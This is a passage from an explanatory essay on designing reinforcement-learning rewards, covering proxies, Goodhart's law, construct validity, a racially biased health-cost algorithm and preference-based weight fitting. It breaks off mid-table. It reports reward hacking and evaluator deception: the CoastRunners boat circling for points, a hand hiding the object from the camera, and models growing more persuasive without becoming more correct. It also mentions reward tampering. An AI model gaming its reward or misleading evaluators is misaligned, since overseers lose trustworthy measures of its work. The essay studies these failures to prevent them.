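# Choosing what a training reward measures, and why errors in the choice go unnoticed

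## What a reward function is and what it means to get one wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act by trial and error, using a number called the reward as its measure of success. Engineers have applied it to board games, video games, robot arms, simulated cars and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. In each case, somebody has to decide what the reward measures. This work is called reward design, and it gets little attention in teaching. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when there is no agreed measure of performance.

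### The basic terms

The learning system, which researchers usually call an agent, acts in steps. At each step it is in some situation, called a state, takes an action, and arrives in a new state. For a robot that collects empty cans, the state might consist of its position and battery charge, and the actions might be to search, wait or go back to the charger. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, which may involve chance. For example, when its battery is low, the robot might head for the charger nine times out of ten. A trajectory is the sequence of all states and actions in one complete run.

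After each step, the agent receives a reward, which a reward function computes from the state, the action and the next state. The can-collecting robot might get 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the whole trajectory, so a policy that spends several unrewarded steps at the charger can still be better if it leads to more cans later.

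The total is the return. Designers often count later rewards for less, and they do this by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose that run A earns nothing for two steps and then 10, while run B earns 2 at each of three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, run A has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and run B has 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, so training favours A. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 2.5 and 3.5, so training favours B. Changing only the discount factor has changed which behaviour counts as better, and it is easy to choose a discount factor without much thought.

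Because of chance, one policy can produce many different trajectories, so designers compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy might produce. Every reward function therefore ranks trajectories and, through them, policies. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the ranking, but changing one reward relative to the others can. Knox and colleagues note that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it maximises.

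### From the goal to the signal

Designing a reward function means turning what people want to happen into numbers an agent can learn from. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes the steps, using a car as the example. The designer lists loose wishes, such as smooth driving or avoiding tolls, and asks why each one matters until more basic objectives appear, like less discomfort for the passenger and lower cost. Discomfort can't be measured directly, so the designer looks for observables that can stand in for the objectives. Shi and Knox suggest the length of the trip in seconds, its cost in dollars, a satisfaction score from the passenger and, as a stand-in for collisions, the peak acceleration. A formula then combines the observables into one number; Shi and Knox use a weighted sum. Somebody writes code to compute the formula, and the agent learns from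 the code's output as the agent receives it during training.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer actually implemented. The terms come from earlier work by Ortega and Maini. In this chain, the goal belongs to the ideal specification, and everything after it belongs to the design specification. According to the paper, the two differ because it is hard to define and measure exactly what people want for most tasks of any complexity, so designers use a proxy that is easier to measure. The reward may also contain bugs or lack details that nobody thought of. Games such as chess are an exception, since winning is the goal and a program can check for a win.

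An error can enter at any link. In an example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the error was in the observable. A robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description of stacking would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. These requirements are easy to leave out because a person asked to stack two blocks takes them for granted.

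A reward function can measure the right quantities and still combine them badly. Travel time and collisions both belong in a car's reward, but if the reward falls by 1 for every minute of travel and by 20 for every collision, a crash that saves twenty-five minutes raises the return.

The most mundane errors in a reward function are bugs in the code. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt to train language models on people's judgements, reports that a routine rewrite of the program flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards negative sentiment instead of positive. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from natural language. The resulting model kept to natural language while producing the worst output it could.

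Finally, the signal may be false even though the code is correct, because the agent's behaviour can affect what the code receives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which the evaluators mistook for a grasp. An agent that acts in the real world could in principle even alter the stored reward function itself, which researchers call reward tampering.

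### The CoastRunners boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a widely retold case of a reward gone wrong. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

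The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The agent still scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the episode to badly designed reward shaping. On their explanation, the extra reward for hitting targets was meant to help the agent along the way, but it changed which policy was best. This does not quite fit OpenAI's account, which mentions no separate reward for finishing that the target rewards could have supplemented. It seems more accurate to call the score a proxy that replaced the goal entirely. On either reading, the learning algorithm worked well, and the fault was in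 the reward the designers chose.

A reward function is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the intended goal. In CoastRunners, people would rank a finished race above a burning boat in a lagoon, but the score ranked them the other way around. Shi and Knox similarly define a human-aligned reward function as one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Misspecification in this sense is a property of the reward function, and it exists before training begins. An agent that never encounters the trajectories the reward overrates may still behave well. The term reward hacking applies once the agent has found such trajectories during training and earns high reward while failing at the goal.

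An agent may also pursue the wrong goal even though its reward was right. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it needs a different remedy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a game that gave a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner around a course and went on following a partner that took the wrong route, while its reward fell further below zero. In practice, one can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The circling boat gets a high score,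 while the agent that runs past the coin gets nothing. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists misspecification and misgeneralisation as separate ways in which a system can come to conflict with its developers' intentions. Kenton and colleagues, however, use "misspecification" more broadly, for mistakes in the training process and in preparing for unfamiliar situations as well as in the reward.

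### Goodhart's law

People knew about the problem with proxies long before CoastRunners. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In the car example, peak acceleration stands in for collisions. It is a reasonable measure across ordinary drives, because a crash involves a violent change of speed and a safe trip generally does not. But a car that never leaves the garage has no acceleration at all, so it gets a perfect score on this term. Training searches for whatever behavior scores best, and this leads away from the ordinary driving in which peak acceleration was informative.

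Goodhart's law predicts that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point will make performance on the true objective worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this across a wide range of environments and reward functions in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that it often happens, though some proxies may hold up, and they offer a geometric explanation of why. Designers may not notice a faulty proxy before the critical point, because until then the reward and the behaviour can both improve, much as they would with a good proxy.

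### How a fault stays hidden

A fault in a reward often goes unnoticed because nothing has yet triggered it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe how designers tend to think of specific training scenarios and make sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. When the agent later meets something different, such as a new type of terrain, the same reward may produce behaviour that nobody wanted. They therefore suggest treating a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in the context for which the designer wrote it. A more skilled learner can also expose a fault. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A reward that caused no trouble with one agent can therefore fail with its successor on the same task.

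Other faults go unnoticed because people judge the trained system by the same measure that contains the fault. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well its systems played racing games, again assuming that the score reflected finishing the race. The circling boat counted as a success on that benchmark. Watching the boat was enough to reveal the problem, and a separate metric, such as the share of races finished, would have revealed it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which language models that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to human evaluators but gave correct answers no more often than before. Anyone who relied on those evaluators to check the trained system would have concluded that it had improved.

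Reward shaping can mislead in a similar way. Knox and colleagues warn that it may speed up learning, which looks like an improvement, while changing the ranking of policies and so lowering the best performance the agent can reach. They also found no research on how to measure how well a reward fits the interests of the people it affects. They gathered from anecdotes that the common practice is to look at the trained policies and consider whether the reward might be contributing to any undesirable behavior.

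That kind of reflection can also go wrong, because people may see the effects of a faulty reward but blame something else. The learning algorithm is an easy thing to blame. A team that reads the flipped Lego block as a sign of poor learning will try to improve the learner, and a better learner may exploit the fault more thoroughly. Similarly, if the flipped sign in the 2019 language-model work had produced incoherent text, as such a bug usually would, the researchers could easily have mistaken the result for an ordinary training failure.

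A recent case shows how long it can take to trace a visible symptom to the reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a news report on the company's investigation, says that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch, and that 66.7 percent of them came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a style setting that accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses. A reward signal meant to mark good answers in that style had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other styles. The fault was harmless and unusually easy to count, unlike, for example, a slight tilt towards flattery. Even so, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, a later model, GPT-5.5, had already started training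 before the company found the root cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately.

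## Choosing the quantities to measure

A reward can favour a behaviour only through the quantities it measures, so designers have to choose those quantities first. Shi and Knox say that even experts commonly do this by trial and error, and they propose a fixed procedure instead. Working through their procedure shows which choices people still have to make and how those choices can go wrong.

### From wishes to fundamental objectives

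Shi and Knox took their first step from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney argues that it is a mistake to look for alternatives before working out what one values, because alternatives matter only as means to those values. A designer who starts from whatever variables a driving simulator happens to output makes much the same mistake.

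The designer instead lists wishes and keeps asking why each one matters, as in the earlier car example. Avoiding traffic and construction, for instance, both matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces them. Objectives that matter only because they serve another are called means objectives, and those that remain at the end are fundamental objectives.

There is no rule for when to stop asking why an objective matters. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article on decisions in the oil industry, gives the example of a pipeline operator for whom fewer accidents are a means to saving lives, protecting the environment and keeping the pipeline running. Keeping it running is itself a means to lower repair costs and higher revenue. A summary of Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an end in one decision can be a means in another. A short trip is a fundamental objective on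 Shi and Knox's list, but a passenger on the way to a meeting gains little by arriving twenty minutes early. A reward that counts every minute would still favor giving up some comfort or safety to save those twenty minutes.

For each fundamental objective, the designer then finds one or more measurable proxies, which Shi and Knox call outcome variables. By their definition, a set of variables captures an objective if some calculation on the variables approximates the objective well enough. They assume that every objective has such a set, and suggest redefining the objectives if one doesn't. If nobody can observe a proxy during training, they suggest measuring its causes instead. If an agent could game a proxy, they suggest adding others, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require behaviour close to the real objective. This advice is sensible, but they offer no way to check whether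 a given set of proxies has that property.

### Choosing a cheap subset

By this point there are usually too many variables to include in a reward. Each one takes resources to measure, and many overlap because one causes another. Shi and Knox therefore draw a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first affects the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. The designer gives each variable a measurement cost and marks those that the reward must account for.

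The reward can leave out some of the marked variables as long as it still covers them. A selection of variables covers a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has at least one direct cause in the graph and the selection covers all of its direct causes.

Suppose a car's designers need a reward that accounts for trip time and passenger discomfort. They can measure four variables: the speed profile (the car's speed at each moment) at a cost of 1, the route at 2, trip time at 1, and discomfort at 5, because somebody has to ask the passengers. In this example's causal graph, the speed profile and route both affect trip time, but only the speed profile affects discomfort.

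| Selection | Cost | Covers trip time? | Covers discomfort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip time, discomfort | 6 | Yes, directly | Yes, directly |
| Speed profile, route | 3 | Yes, through both causes | Yes, through its only cause |
| Speed profile, trip time | 2 | Yes, directly | Yes, through its only cause |
| Speed profile | 1 | No, because the route is missing | Yes, through its only cause |

The cheapest selection that covers both is speed profile and trip time, at a cost of 2.

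With four variables, one can check every selection by hand, but the number of selections doubles with each new variable. Shi and Knox avoid checking them all by proving that a selection works exactly when it blocks every path of arrows from a variable without causes to a marked variable. The example has three such paths: from speed profile to trip time, from route to trip time, and from speed profile to discomfort. Finding the cheapest way to block all the paths is a standard problem called minimum cut, and fast algorithms for it have existed for decades.

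### Rewarding causes instead of outcomes

The easiest reward to measure in this example uses the speed profile instead of a measure of discomfort. This is sound only if the graph is complete and the designers know how speed affects discomfort.

Suppose one possible route is a short cut over cobblestones, so the route also affects discomfort, but the designers have left out the arrow from route to discomfort. A car that takes the short cut at its usual speed arrives sooner and gets a higher reward, but its passengers are less comfortable. If the designers add the missing arrow, the cheapest selection becomes speed profile and route, at a cost of 3, and the new reward measures neither of the two outcomes that anyone cared about.

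A complete graph shows that speed affects discomfort, but somebody still has to work out how a list of speeds translates into a degree of discomfort, for example whether ten gentle stops are worse than one hard one. Fitting the reward's weights to people's preferences, which is Shi and Knox's third step, helps only if people can tell from a speed profile how the trip would feel. JPT also warns against scoring a means objective alongside the fundamental objectives it serves, because this risks double counting. In the example, the speed profile is in the reward to represent discomfort, but it also affects trip time, which has its own term.

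Shi and Knox justify the substitution by saying that a downstream variable reflects the effects of its upstream variables. This is true, but it seems a better argument for measuring the downstream variable. Even if nobody had thought of the cobblestones, they would have affected passengers' ratings.

Their way of removing loops can also lead to strange results. They note that trip time and collisions affect each other, and they keep only the arrow from the variable that can be measured first. They take this to be trip time, which is odd, since nobody knows how long a trip takes until it is over. And if trip time were the only cause of collisions in the graph, a reward that measured trip time alone would cover collisions by their definition.

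The method depends on getting the graph right, and Shi and Knox assume that experts, or perhaps a program, can determine the causal links. Data alone will not usually be enough. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many different causal graphs can produce the same data, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. When some links or costs are unclear, Shi and Knox suggest starting with all the marked variables and replacing expensive ones with cheaper causes until the total fits a budget. This is the same substitution, with less assurance that it is valid. They prove that their algorithm finds the cheapest cover of a given graph, but they report no experiments on whether the resulting rewards lead to good behaviour.

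The substitution also conflicts with standard advice. Knox and colleagues cite the main textbooks on artificial intelligence and on reinforcement learning, which both tell designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should achieve it. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 rewarded behaviour that was only a sign of good driving. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably. A speed profile is a similar quantity, because passengers care about it only for its effects. Shi and Knox themselves make the same criticism of reward shaping in their later paper.

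Measuring causes does have advantages. A simulator has no passengers to ask, and an agent learns more easily from a signal at every moment than from a single rating at the end. Designers who train on the speed profile for these reasons could still ask passengers about a sample of real trips to check whether the speed profile is a good substitute for their ratings.

### Whether a proxy measures the right thing

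Because the causal graph contains only measurable variables, no calculation on it can show whether those variables capture the fundamental objectives. Shi and Knox assumed at an earlier step that they do. They measure collisions by peak acceleration, and allow jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, to be used instead. But a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist may well have a higher peak acceleration than a car that hits one.

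Social scientists have long dealt with this problem, because they study things like intelligence and political ideology that nobody can measure directly. They call such a thing a construct, and the way they turn it into numbers its operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the numbers capture the construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, and recommend the idea of construct validity to them.

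A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results as long as the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, an accelerometer gives very consistent readings, but they may consistently fail to distinguish a crash from an emergency stop.

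Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity, and each can be applied to peak acceleration as a measure of collisions. Peak acceleration has face validity, meaning that its values look plausible, because violent crashes produce high peaks. It has poor content validity, which requires a measure to include everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else, because it can miss a slow collision with a pedestrian and it picks up hard braking. One could assess convergent validity by comparing peak acceleration with an established measure of collisions, such as crash reports, and discriminant validity by looking for correlations that collisions don't explain, such as a correlation with potholes.

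A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related things that weren't used to compute it, such as repair bills. It has hypothesis validity if it supports well-founded existing beliefs about the construct, such as the belief that crashes are more common on ice. Peak acceleration might make most icy drives look safer, because the tyres can't grip well enough for hard braking. Finally, consequential validity depends on what happens when people use the measure. Training a car to keep its peak acceleration low could discourage it from braking hard when a child runs into the road.

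Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it, so no single test settles it. Construct validity has received limited attention in the evaluation of AI systems, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), although *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has applied Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models that judge other models' output.

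### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, describe a well-documented failure of this kind in American health care. They studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The algorithm predicts a target instead of learning from a reward, but its developers had to choose that target, just as a reward designer has to choose what to measure.

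The programmes are meant for the patients who will benefit most. Health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest need, and the developers measured need by a patient's medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for enrolment, and primary care doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

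Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records, which included diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, and compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

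The disparity arose because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including lower trust in the health system, the way doctors treat Black patients, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments even with insurance. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

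This also explains why accuracy checks missed the problem. The checks compared predicted costs with actual costs, and the algorithm did well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type also measured accuracy by cost prediction. As with OpenAI's boat race, the people checking the system used the same faulty measure. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

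Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each predictor ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
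| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first predictor to the third, even though all three did reasonably well on each other's targets. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might therefore have thought the choice of target unimportant. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

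Jacobs and Wallach use this case to illustrate their tests. Cost has face validity, because sicker patients tend to cost more. But it lacks content validity as a measure of need, because it also reflects access to care. The share of Black patients among those selected was smaller than one would expect given that Black Americans are in worse health on average, which is a warning about discriminant validity. Black and White patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, which is a failure of predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach were writing after the fault had become public, so this doesn't prove that the tests would have caught it beforehand. The test of predictive validity also requires both medical records and insurance claims, and somebody has to think of comparing them.

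More information doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains this with two people who have the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But the same person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the data therefore improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime. More generally, the paper proves that when predictions depend linearly on a piece of information, it is better to leave it out if its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs, given everything else in the model. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only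 by independent random noise, more information generally helps.

They found the same effect in a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict costs, one on all the available information and one on current health alone. The model trained on current health alone selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme. It also selected more Black patients.

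In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues doubt that construct validity is enough. They argue that cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable measure of how much health care people use. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that cost is not a valid measure because they take the construct to be need. The two groups disagree mostly about which construct to test, and the tests can't settle that. Adebamowo and colleagues are right that someone must first ask whether the construct is the right target, but their example doesn't show that the tests fail once someone has chosen the right construct.

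Need is itself a stand-in for benefit, and the study didn't test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programmes. Counting chronic conditions can also mislead because, as Adebamowo and colleagues point out, a record without a disease may only mean that nobody tested for it. The 84 percent improvement relies on this count, which understates Black patients' needs if they are less likely to get a diagnosis. The blood tests are some protection against this, but only for patients who had them.

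### Whose goals count and what gets left out

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost as the target reasonable, because the programmes exist partly to save money. They add that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even an insurer that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs. A patient would presumably want the algorithm to predict health. Designers have to decide whose goals count before they can say whether a measure is valid.

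For a self-driving car, the people with a stake include passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents. Knox and colleagues point out that the weight each group deserves may differ between manufacturers and between regions with different driving cultures. They suggest that the ideal might require many reward functions, or a single one that takes the context into account. Shi and Knox's procedure has no step for choosing whose objectives to list. It starts from an existing description of the task, and a manufacturer's description might omit the residents of a street that its cars use as a short cut.

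People also forget their own objectives. In three studies, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked participants to list their objectives for an important decision and later to identify which objectives were relevant to them. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The same thing happened in a case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm. A reward designer, who has to think of other people's objectives as well, is unlikely to do better, though none of this research was about reward design.

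Asking why each objective matters is only a partial remedy. It can turn "avoid tolls" into "minimise cost", but it probably won't lead from there to noise in residential streets. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, tested several ways of helping people list more objectives. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories of objectives, and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Both increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. A designer could easily use either before drawing a causal graph. Any objective still missing will have no variable in the graph, and the designer will have to find it in a later check for missing attributes.

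Convenience also influences the choice. Medical costs are well measured and already recorded in insurance claims, while health has many dimensions and no single, precise measure. Shi and Knox build convenience into their method, since the algorithm looks for the set of variables that covers the outcomes at the lowest total cost. The designer can raise a variable's cost to reflect its poor quality, but a variable either covers an outcome or doesn't, so a rough substitute covers the outcome as fully as a good one.

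Some tools help people choose among measures that have already been recorded. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested one called AEquity on the health-cost case. The researchers compared three targets already in the dataset, which were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Using records from 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, they could tell which target would lead to the least bias. However, the method can't suggest a measure that nobody has collected.

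## Combining the measurements into one reward

Once designers have chosen their quantities, they have to turn them into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a measured quantity, such as trip time, and its weight w is negative if people want less of that quantity.

### Weights as rates of exchange

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking of trajectories. A ratio is the amount of one quantity that makes up for one unit of another. The car that loses 1 for every minute and 20 for every collision is penalized as much for one collision as for twenty minutes of travel. The ratio depends on the units, so if someone starts recording the trip in seconds without adjusting the weight, the car is penalized as much for one collision as for twenty seconds of travel.

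It is hard to judge weights by looking at a formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use a reward from earlier research for an agent that sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic:

R = −10C − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in s|

Here C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, and s is the strictness of the lockdown, from 0 to 4. Having one percent of the population critically ill lowers the reward as much as the strictest lockdown does, and changing the rules by one stage lowers it as much as having 0.2 percent critically ill. Stating the trade-offs this way lets people who can't read code disagree with them.

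Another version of this reward adds a penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low, which is meant to represent the political damage. If nobody is infected, tightening by one stage incurs a penalty of 10, the same as having the entire population critically ill for one step. It seems unlikely that anyone would have agreed to this trade-off if it had been described to them in words.

A weighted sum also applies the same rate everywhere, even when saving another minute doesn't help a passenger who is already early. Designers can address this by changing the quantities, for example by counting minutes late instead of minutes travelled. The power of 1.5 in the lockdown formula similarly penalizes each further stage more than the last. Shi and Knox cite this flexibility in defending weighted sums. Such sums are also easy to interpret, and Shi and Knox's method of setting weights requires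 them. But changing the quantities hides some of the judgement about trade-offs in their definitions, where fitting the weights can't correct it.

### When one number is enough

The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward computed from the latest step alone can represent people's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. They must rank every pair of prospects, though ties are allowed, and they must not be circular. Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not change which is better. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Finally, adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a discount factor that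 depends on the step, but must not reverse it.

Hard limits can break these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest trips possible, provided that the risk of a collision stays below some level. No choice of weights on time and safety describes this goal, because reducing the risk further has no value once it is below the limit, and no amount of time saved makes up for a risk above it. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a goal of this type violates the conditions on mixing and on gambles. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the conditions also rule out values that people consider incomparable. A designer who thinks nobody can compare a passenger's time with a pedestrian's life still has to compare them by choosing a weight for each.

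Some simple tasks are impossible to express for another reason. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If north is among the best actions at one square and east is among the best at the next, a policy that goes north and then east is as good as one that never turns. A reward that depends only on the current step can't penalise the turn. Including the robot's previous direction in the state would solve this.

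Abel and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that finds a reward for a given task or determines that none exists. It needs a complete model of a small environment and a list of the acceptable policies, so it is of little use for a car. For most designers, the harder problem is finding suitable weights when they do exist.

### Finding weights by asking for comparisons

Few people could say how many extra minutes of travel they would accept to avoid one hard stop, but people may be able to say which of two trips they would rather take. In the third step of their procedure, Shi and Knox use such answers to find the weights.

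Suppose a car's reward falls by w₁ for each minute and by w₂ for each hard stop. Every pair of weights is a point on a plane. A passenger says that a 30-minute trip without hard stops is better than a 20-minute trip with one. So 30w₁ < 20w₁ + w₂, which means w₂ > 10w₁. The line w₂ = 10w₁ runs through the origin, and the passenger's answer rules out every point on one side of it. Each further answer adds another line, and the remaining points form a wedge. We can stop asking once the wedge is narrow, because only the ratio of the weights affects how the reward ranks trips.

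The same method works for any number of weights. If w lists the weights, and x_A and x_B list the measured quantities for trips A and B, a preference for A means that w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat surface through the origin, and each new answer rules out some of the remaining weights.

A good question cuts through the middle of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a lot of it. If a hard stop is worth somewhere between 0 and 64 minutes, the first question is about 32 minutes, and the second is about 16 or 48, depending on the answer. Ten answers narrow the range to about four seconds. With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ = nr/ε, r is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. Because of the logarithm, making the weights ten times as precise adds only a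 fixed number of questions per weight. Shi and Knox make up the trips to get the cuts they want, so no car has to drive them.

They consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, since every question concerns something earlier answers left open. But this means the method can't detect a careless answer. Suppose a hard stop is really worth 15 minutes to the passenger, who says by mistake that it is worth more than 32. Every later question will be about a value between 32 and 64. The passenger will correctly answer "less" each time, and the program will settle on a value just above 32 without any sign of trouble. Repeating a few of the early questions would guard against this with little extra effort.

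### Testing the approach on imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a similar method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). Learning from preferences often requires the agent to act in the real world or in an expensive simulator to produce trajectories for people to compare, and EARS was meant to avoid this.

EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list objectives, discard any that can't be measured, and write a short program to compute each remaining quantity. They also guess the range of each quantity's total over a run. EARS then makes up trajectories by drawing totals at random from these ranges, so each one is only a short list of numbers. It looks for a pair whose comparison varies most across the weights that are still plausible. The two can differ in at most two quantities,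 which makes them easier to compare. A human or automated judge then picks the better trajectory.

One version of EARS treats every answer as exact, as Shi and Knox do. The other allows for errors by using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's return minus B's. The probability is 50 percent if the returns are equal and 88 percent if A's is higher by 2. A single odd answer then shifts the weights a little but doesn't rule any out.

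The researchers used three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two target reward functions for EARS to recover. The score is a rank correlation between how the learned reward and the target rank 500 trajectories, so 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they have no correlation.

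They compared EARS with simply asking a language model to write the reward. That model received a description of the target, which another language model had written after seeing the target's code. For the lockdown task, the description even stated the rates of exchange. In the results below, a language model used the same description to answer EARS's comparisons.

| Target reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
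|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, without the political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
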